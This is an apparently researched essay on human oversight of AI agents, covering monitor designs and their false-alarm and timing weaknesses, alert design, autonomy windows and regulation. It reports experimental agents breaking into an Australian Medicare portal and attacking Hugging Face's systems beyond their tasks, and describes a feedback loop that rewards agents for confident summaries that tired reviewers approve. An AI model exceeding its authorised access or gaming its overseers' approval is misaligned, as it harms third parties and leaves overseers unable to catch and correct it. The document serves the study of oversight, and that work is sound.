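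Gu and colleagues trained a monitor, StepSafe, to respond differently as an agent approaches a violation. Before the risk is visible, the monitor earns a reward for letting the agent continue. Between the first sign of risk and the violation, it earns the most for asking a question, such as whether a revenue figure is meant to be public, and half as much for stopping the agent. At the last step where the violation can still be prevented, only stopping the agent earns a reward.

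They compared it with other monitors on 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks. These are some of the results:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs left alone |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| StepSafe (larger version) | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.0% | 80.9% |

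The two monitors that missed the fewest unsafe runs also interrupted most of the safe ones. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's rates would be hard to tolerate if unsafe runs are rare. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 are unsafe. The monitor would stop about 8 of them in time but also interrupt about 173 of the 990 safe runs, which is 21 false alarms for every real one. Safe runs in a benchmark may be harder to judge than ordinary work, so the ratio in practice could be much lower. But a developer who gets anything like 21 false alarms in a row will probably treat the next alert the way she treats a permission prompt.

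A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, turn this into a calculation. Their monitor checks at every step whether a simple rule applies, such as "the agent has repeated an earlier action and the action has failed". It keeps a running measure of the evidence, which starts at 1 and which each step multiplies by

e^(λX) / (1 − p + p·e^λ)

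Here X is 1 if the rule applies at that step and 0 if it doesn't, p is how often the rule applies in runs that need no help, and λ sets how strongly each step counts. If p is 0.1 and e^λ is 6, a step where the rule applies multiplies the evidence by 4, and any other step multiplies it by two-thirds. With a threshold of 10, two such steps in a row are enough to stop the run, since 4 × 4 = 16. This threshold keeps the chance of a false stop below 10%, provided the rule has at most a 10% chance of applying at each step of a run that needs no help.

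To bring that chance below 1%, the threshold has to rise to 100, and the monitor then needs four such steps in a row to reach it. The two extra steps hardly matter if the agent is rerunning a broken test, but they matter a great deal if one of them publishes the folder. In a trial on software repair tasks with a small model, the researchers' monitor cut the amount of text the model processed by 34%, but it wrongly stopped about 14% of the runs that needed no intervention.

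The uneventful steps matter because they lower the evidence again. Modgil tested a monitor that scored an agent's "frustration" and raised an alarm when the score passed a fixed level. In all five runs, the score passed that level between actions 12 and 21 and stayed above it, so the monitor raised alarms on 39% to 83% of actions. Modgil first attributed this to the agents, which seemed never to recover from difficulty. According to a later correction, the monitor could not register a recovery, so the score could only rise.

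Waiting also helps only if evidence of failure appears later in the record. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well various methods could predict failure from the early part of a run. It measured the chance that a method rated a failing run as riskier than a successful one, where 0.5 is guesswork. On one set of coding runs, the methods scored between 0.53 and 0.82. On a second set, the best score was 0.65 with the early part of the runs and 0.67 with the finished runs. For work like the second set, waiting delays intervention and improves prediction very little.

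Some monitors flag harmful runs early only because they react to harmless steps. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that looks for 847 suspicious patterns in an agent's code. It flagged 86% of the runs in which an agent went beyond its task to do something harmful, but more than three-quarters of those alarms came on harmless steps before anything had gone wrong. Only 23% came within three steps after the first bad action, about what random timing would achieve, compared with 89% for a monitor that used a language model. The runs were synthetic and about 13 steps long. The three-step allowance is also generous, because an alarm one step after a deletion is already too late to prevent it.

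If the harness can detect an irreversible action, it can ease the conflict by holding that action while the monitor reviews everything that led up to it. The supervisors in *ReplayRCA* worked this way. The monitor then has as much evidence as it can get before the harm, and the release notes stay private during the review. This method doesn't help when damage builds up through many small steps, none of which is an obvious place to stop.

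### Explaining the problem to someone who has just arrived

Pausing a run at the right moment achieves little if the person who responds doesn't understand why it stopped. The monitor has a record of the run's 400 actions, but the developer may have been asleep for the last eight hours.

Hossain and colleagues ran an approval experiment that collected 960 decisions from 80 volunteers, and they designed its fourth interface for this situation. It contained the same facts as the interface with the full log, but arranged them around the consequence of the pending action. The user's original restriction appeared word for word at the top, followed by the exact action, the relevant earlier steps and a statement of their combined effect. For the release notes, the statement might read: "The folder contains July's revenue, copied from an internal report. Publishing would let anyone read it." The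 interface didn't label the action a violation, so the volunteers had to compare the effect with the restriction themselves.

To produce such a statement, the software tracks where each file's contents came from. A file inherits the sources of everything the agent used to write it, so the internal report becomes a source of the draft and of the folder that contains it. The tracker keeps this link even if nothing private ended up in the draft. This avoids losing track of a real leak but can cause false alarms.

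| Harmful requests approved | Full log | Combined consequence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39 of 120 | 29 of 120 |
| Problem visible in the request itself | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Problem visible only in combination with earlier steps | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Workflows of 12 steps | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Problem depends on a chain across several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

After adjustment, the overall difference was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the new interface, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Volunteers approved 85.8% of the legitimate requests with the new interface, slightly fewer than with the log. Their median time was 33 seconds, 5 seconds less than with the log, and they found the interface about as demanding (43.0 on the workload scale). It seems to have saved them some of the work of piecing the history together, but left them with nearly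 as much to think about.

It made no difference to violations that depended on a chain across several steps. The groups in the table are small and overlap, so this may also be chance, but it is worrying because long runs allow long chains. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may compress too much, and that people may need to see each link, from report to draft to folder to website.

Every statement the volunteers read was correct, which a real monitor can't guarantee. In a separate test without people, the monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 51 when parts of the record were missing. When the researchers removed the user's own restriction, it caught 30, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. The researchers warn that people may trust a confident but wrong summary, and propose an experiment with deliberately faulty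 summaries.

StepSafe's output covers similar ground. It includes the limit at issue, the earliest step that supports the concern, how close the run is to breaking the limit, and a question for the user. Taken together, the two designs suggest that an alert should contain:

- the user's instruction that is at stake, in her own words
- the exact action on hold, taken from the harness's records and not from the agent's description of it
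- what that action would do in combination with earlier steps, and whether anyone could undo it
- the earliest step that gave cause for concern, with links to the steps in between
- anything relevant that the monitor could not find out
- a question that the user can answer, and what the agent will do until she does

At eight in the morning, the hotel developer might then read that the agent is waiting to publish the documentation folder, which contains July's revenue, although she had said revenue was private. She would see that the agent copied the figure from an internal report at step 14 and moved it to the folder at step 52, and that she couldn't reliably withdraw it once it was public. The alert would also state that the monitor has no information on whether the chain has already announced its July results. She could then choose whether to remove the figure before publishing, and would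 see that the agent has kept the folder private and spent the night on the remaining tests. She could check step 14 and answer within a minute. If the alert contained only "possible data leak, session paused", she would have to search 400 actions for the reason or click "continue" without it.

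## How much autonomy can be granted while people keep control

How much the developer can safely leave to an agent depends on what could happen before she responds. She can settle the question about July's revenue at eight in the morning because the agent kept the folder private overnight. If it had published the folder at midnight, the same alert would have reached her too late to prevent a leak.

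### Duration, permissions and reversibility

An autonomy window is what an agent may do, and for how long, before it has to involve a person. To describe one, the developer needs to state these two limits and how much of the result someone could undo.

Most scales of autonomy describe only how person and machine share decisions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. A scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted from the levels of driving automation, collected with other measures in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), comes closer to the idea of an autonomy window. At the scale's second-highest level, the agent performs all tasks alone in certain circumstances, and a person keeps oversight when those circumstances don't hold. An autonomy window also specifies what those circumstances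 are.

On Monday night, the hotel developer might let the agent work for ten hours on a separate branch, with a copy of the booking database and no internet access for its commands. If everything goes wrong, she deletes the branch and the copy and has lost one night. On Tuesday, she might give it five minutes and permission to change the live database so that it can correct one guest's record. Tuesday's session is much riskier despite being shorter, because a badly written command could delete 41,000 bookings in two seconds.

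But she can reverse Monday's work only until she merges and releases it. She first has to review ten hours of changes, and she could easily miss the choice of UTC. The long window postpones the risk until the release, which she can schedule and prepare for.

Few agent actions seem irreversible on their own. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a 400-action run would contain about three irreversible actions, and the developer could easily approve each one. But Claude classified the calls, and it judged each one separately. An edit to a login check looks reversible when judged this way, even if it introduces a flaw that reaches the public an hour later.

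*Defining AI Agents* notes that most evaluations of an agent's autonomy rely on capability tests. A high score would be a poor reason to grant Tuesday's window. An agent that makes half as many mistakes is less likely to delete the bookings, but the deletion would still take two seconds, leaving people little time to stop it.

### Noticing and responding before the harm is done

A person can control an agent by intervening only if

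N + R < H

N is the time it takes to notice the problem, R is the time it takes to respond, and H is the time until the harm becomes irreversible. N and H both start when the agent begins the harmful course of action, and R starts once someone has noticed. Responding includes understanding the problem, deciding what to do and waiting for the stop to take effect.

Suppose that at 10 p.m. on Monday the agent starts rewriting the date functions in a way that would corrupt new bookings, and that the release is due at 2 p.m. on Tuesday. H is 16 hours. The developer reads the agent's summary at 8 a.m., so N is 10 hours, and she needs half an hour to understand the problem and discard the branch. That takes 10.5 hours in total and leaves 5.5 to spare. If the release happens only when she starts it herself, she has as long as she needs.

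For the deletion, H is two seconds. Even if she is watching the screen, she might need five seconds to read the command and one more to press stop. A clearer alert could save a second or two, but not enough. To prevent the deletion, she has to withdraw the permission in advance or have the harness hold the command until she answers.

She can also lengthen H. If the hotel chain keeps each nightly backup for two weeks, she has up to two weeks to restore most of the deleted bookings. Bookings made since the last backup are still permanently lost after two seconds, so a single command can have two deadlines.

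A delay works in a similar way for emails. Suppose outgoing messages wait in a queue for 30 minutes, a monitor flags a bad one after 1 minute, and the developer usually replies within 10. That is fast enough during the day. At night, when she takes eight hours to reply, the delay works only if the queue holds flagged messages until she answers. She should also plan for her slow replies. If one daytime reply in five takes more than half an hour, a queue that releases everything after 30 minutes will send at least one in five of the messages flagged during the day before she replies.

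Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because a person can respond in time and still make the wrong decision. Several of the AI supervisors in *ReplayRCA* stepped in on every failing run and rescued fewer than half of them.

### Late discoveries at OpenAI

Two incidents in 2026 show how long it can take people to notice a problem. Both involved experimental models that OpenAI was training or testing internally without all the safeguards of its public products, so the incidents aren't typical of a coding agent on a developer's machine. But OpenAI had the records and expertise to investigate, which many users of agents lack.

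In June, OpenAI gave a model an ordinary research task about public spending on medicines for skin conditions. The agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
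|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

To prevent the access, someone would have had to notice and stop the agent within about an hour. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice, and another 34 days passed before the agency confirmed the weakness. The agency's own systems also missed the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), criticised OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also examine the government's failure to detect the breach.

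OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records, so the damage may be small, but working out what had happened took time. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials. By the end of the month, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI apologised for the incidents and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

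OpenAI had records of the agent's activity all along, but a log shortens N only if a person or program reads it in time. The review that uncovered the Medicare access began after the Hugging Face incident in July. Through the same review, OpenAI discovered on 29 September that its agents had also reached non-public bushfire data through a New South Wales government website in June. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI had 50 petabytes of records to go through.

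The response in the Hugging Face case was faster but still too slow. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to solve a set of cybersecurity tests. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it had disabled certain safeguards so that the tests would show what the models could do. It also concludes that its production guardrails would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If that is right, the delay came from running the agents without those guardrails, which a company can fix much more easily than it can speed up its staff. However, this is OpenAI's own judgement in hindsight. Even with detection, the monitor would have had to pause the agent automatically to stop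 the Medicare access, because an alert left in someone's inbox until nine in the morning would have been read four hours too late.

### Whether experienced users still supervise

Most users of coding agents are nowhere near such extremes, and Anthropic argues that they supervise well in a way of their own. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people give the agent more freedom as they gain experience but also interrupt it more often:

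| Measure | Starting value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with around 10 sessions) | about 9% (more experienced users) |
| Length of the longest 0.1% of turns | under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
| Human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

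Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action before it runs, while experienced users let the agent work and interrupt it when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell. Anthropic concludes from this that a person can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as she can intervene when it matters.

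The longest turns grew steadily longer, with no jump when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users were trusting the agent more and giving it more ambitious work, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. But these turns are only about one in a thousand, and the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter again after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that a rush of new users changed the mix of users, and that people went back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

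Anthropic acknowledges that interruptions may also rise because experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input however closely anyone is watching. It adds that Claude Code then required approval for each action by default, so some of the increase in auto-approval may just be people changing a setting they disliked.

The difference between new and experienced users may also reflect which users stay. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. To show that experience changes how people use auto-approval, Anthropic would have to follow the same users from their first session to their 750th.

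Counting interruptions per turn is also a problem because turns differ in length. If experienced users' turns are more than 1.8 times as long as beginners', experienced users interrupt less often per hour of agent work, even though they interrupt 9% of turns and beginners interrupt 5%. New users also correct the agent by refusing permission prompts, which people who auto-approve everything no longer do. The interruption rate can therefore rise while total human correction falls.

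Anthropic treats more interruptions by its customers as a sign of active monitoring, and fewer interventions by its own staff as a sign that agents are becoming more independent with better results. These interpretations could both be right, since the groups and measures differ. But if either an increase or a decrease can be a good sign, the number of interventions doesn't show whether people oversee agents well. To judge that, we would need to know how often a run needed a person and how often someone stepped in when it did.

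Newer figures don't settle this. Auto mode has been the default on most Claude Code plans since August, so a further rise in auto-approval would be weak evidence about users' trust. Cursor reports that its Auto-review mode interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats, but that figure doesn't include times when users step in unasked. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development and works fully autonomously on none of the parts measured. That estimate is about who directs the work, and people can remain formally in charge without catching many problems.

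The survey by Wu and colleagues fits Anthropic's argument less well, because developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more without close review. Anthropic's data on agents built by its customers show a similar pattern. Claude judged that a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. As Anthropic says, approving each step of a long task is less practical, but people presumably also have the most to contribute on complex tasks. Anthropic's evidence shows that many experienced users are still involved, but it doesn't show that they step in at the right moments.

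### The irony of automation

Even a developer who supervises well today may get worse at it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation. The operator is then poorly prepared for the rare, difficult cases that the machine hands over.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that supervising an agent gradually erodes the skill and awareness that supervision requires, and that current products make this worse. An agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, and the user has to follow them while doing her own work.

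If they are right, N and R grow over time. Suppose a bad change to the booking system does irreversible harm after 30 minutes. This year, the developer notices such a change in 5 minutes and needs 10 to understand and stop it, so she has 15 minutes to spare. After two years of leaving the date functions to the agent, she might need 10 minutes to notice the change and 40 to understand and stop it, because she no longer knows the code. The agent's permissions haven't changed, and it may even make fewer mistakes, but she can no longer intervene in time to control it.

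The evidence for this is uneven. Some of it comes from coding agents:

- A study by Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests.
- The developers in that study also grew distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems harder to find.
- Developers have written about how dull it is to sit and approve an agent's work.

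These findings concern shortcuts and attention, and so does the drop in refusals among Anthropic's paid testers as they answered more prompts. A tired reviewer can recover after a night's sleep, but lost skill takes much longer to rebuild.

Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for loss of skill comes mostly from research on other technology. Bainbridge wrote long before language models existed. Later studies of automation found that operators who only monitor a system lose track of what it is doing. Other research found weaker critical thinking among people who used AI heavily. One experiment measured lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but writing an essay is very different from noticing that an agent is about to delete a database.

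The same thing could plausibly happen with coding agents, since a developer who stops writing date functions will probably forget some of the details. A direct test would randomly assign developers to work with or without agents for six months, then measure how long each group took to find the fault in a failing run. None of the findings about coding agents above comes from such a test.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the decline could reinforce itself. Companies train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of their work. A tired user approves a confident summary that is easy to skim, and if the company counts that approval as success, it rewards the agent for writing more summaries of that kind. The next user then has even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and don't claim to have observed all of it.

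### Keeping people able to intervene

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for agent developers and for the organisations that use agents. Some make users think before they approve, such as prompting them to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or to state the assumption their approval rests on. Others save users' attention for decisions that need it, by limiting what the agent can do without approval and presenting related changes together.

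Organisations can protect skill and alertness more directly by having developers regularly do some of the work without AI, enforcing breaks, and dividing the supervision of long runs into shifts. If the hotel chain had a second developer in a distant time zone, a question at midnight could get an answer in 15 minutes instead of eight hours. The chain could then grant the agent a wider window at night. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person who approves the work should not benefit from its approval, which a single developer with a deadline can't arrange.

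Their most useful suggestion may be to plant known errors in an agent's output and check whether the reviewer finds them. If the developer catches 4 of 10 planted errors, her employer can roughly estimate that she misses 60% of errors, which it couldn't learn by counting approvals or interruptions. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers worked in much the same way. An employer could repeat the test every few months and narrow the agent's permissions if the developer's results got worse.

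These tests are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could misuse the results to judge performance. Staff might learn to look for planted errors and neglect real ones. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on their proposals, some of which are new.

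They answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people judge a search engine's results but authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The difference between results and actions is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn. Developers might, for instance, learn which kinds of commands to check more carefully.

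Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they warn that explanations can be wrong or create unjustified trust, and that using them takes the same critical thinking that is in decline. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives the objection some support, because volunteers who saw the full history approved fewer harmful requests. But they did so in one short session, so we don't know whether the benefit would last through a year of daily use.

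The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on users' preferences won't produce them if users prefer agreeable answers to accurate ones. The incidents at OpenAI support their first point, since the agent in the Medicare case broke into the portal while carrying out a harmless assignment.

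Auto-approve modes make the disagreement more pressing. A classifier doesn't get tired, and it spares the developer most of the prompts that would wear her down. But she also loses routine contact with the agent's work, so when she does have to step in, she may know less about the project than she did when she approved every command. The chain could use some of the time saved to have her practise.

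### What rules should require

Anthropic considers it too early for rules to prescribe how people should interact with agents. It opposes requiring a person to approve every action, which it expects to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It thinks regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene effectively.

Anthropic sells the agent in question, so it benefits from fewer compulsory approvals. But the evidence supports its position, since people who answer many permission prompts catch few dangerous commands. The alternative is for users to be "in a position to intervene," which a company could claim merely because the screen has a stop button. The timing condition would make that claim testable by requiring the company to state, for each serious harm an agent could cause, how quickly the harm becomes irreversible and how quickly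 its staff have noticed and responded in drills.

The Singapore Consensus would relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording what coding agents do and why, shows how this could work. It describes five levels of autonomy, from an agent that only suggests code to one that merges and releases it without supervision. An agent earns each level separately for each type of task. For example, it can edit files without step-by-step approval only if every claim it makes about its work is either verified or clearly flagged. It loses the level automatically if its results get worse, as they might after a model upgrade.

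Showing that an agent is reliable takes many runs. If an agent completes 20 upgrades without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence, assuming the runs are similar and independent). Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 consecutive runs without one. A hotel chain will never collect that many, and a new model would reset the count. A good record can therefore justify longer runs on a separate branch much sooner than access to the live database.

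An agent's verified results are better evidence than its approval rate that it can be given more autonomy, because approvals may only reflect fatigue. In a simulation by Shukla and colleagues, their agent Hedwig skipped the review of low-risk plans after a permissive developer had approved 95% of its requests, although it still stopped for files that affect security. Claude Code users accept 97% of prompts, so the typical user would meet that standard.

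Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, people must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, override or reverse them, and intervene. They must also stay alert to their own tendency to trust the machine too much. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what an overseer should be able to do but include little about whether a person realistically can do it at each decision.

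The requirement isn't in force yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Article 14 also has limited reach over coding agents because it covers only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its maker intends it for one of eight areas, such as the administration of justice or access to education. Those areas don't include hotel bookings or software development in general. The classification doesn't depend on how dangerous an agent's permissions are, so an agent that could wipe a company's live database may fall outside the rule.

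Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 could widen the high-risk category. They treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the rest of the material indicates that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A company that adapts a general agent to a high-risk purpose, such as deciding school admissions, takes on the provider's duties.

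Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. The Act's drafters had in mind systems that produce a prediction or recommendation, which a person can disregard before anything happens. If an agent has already deleted the bookings, the developer's right to override its decision does little good unless there is a backup.
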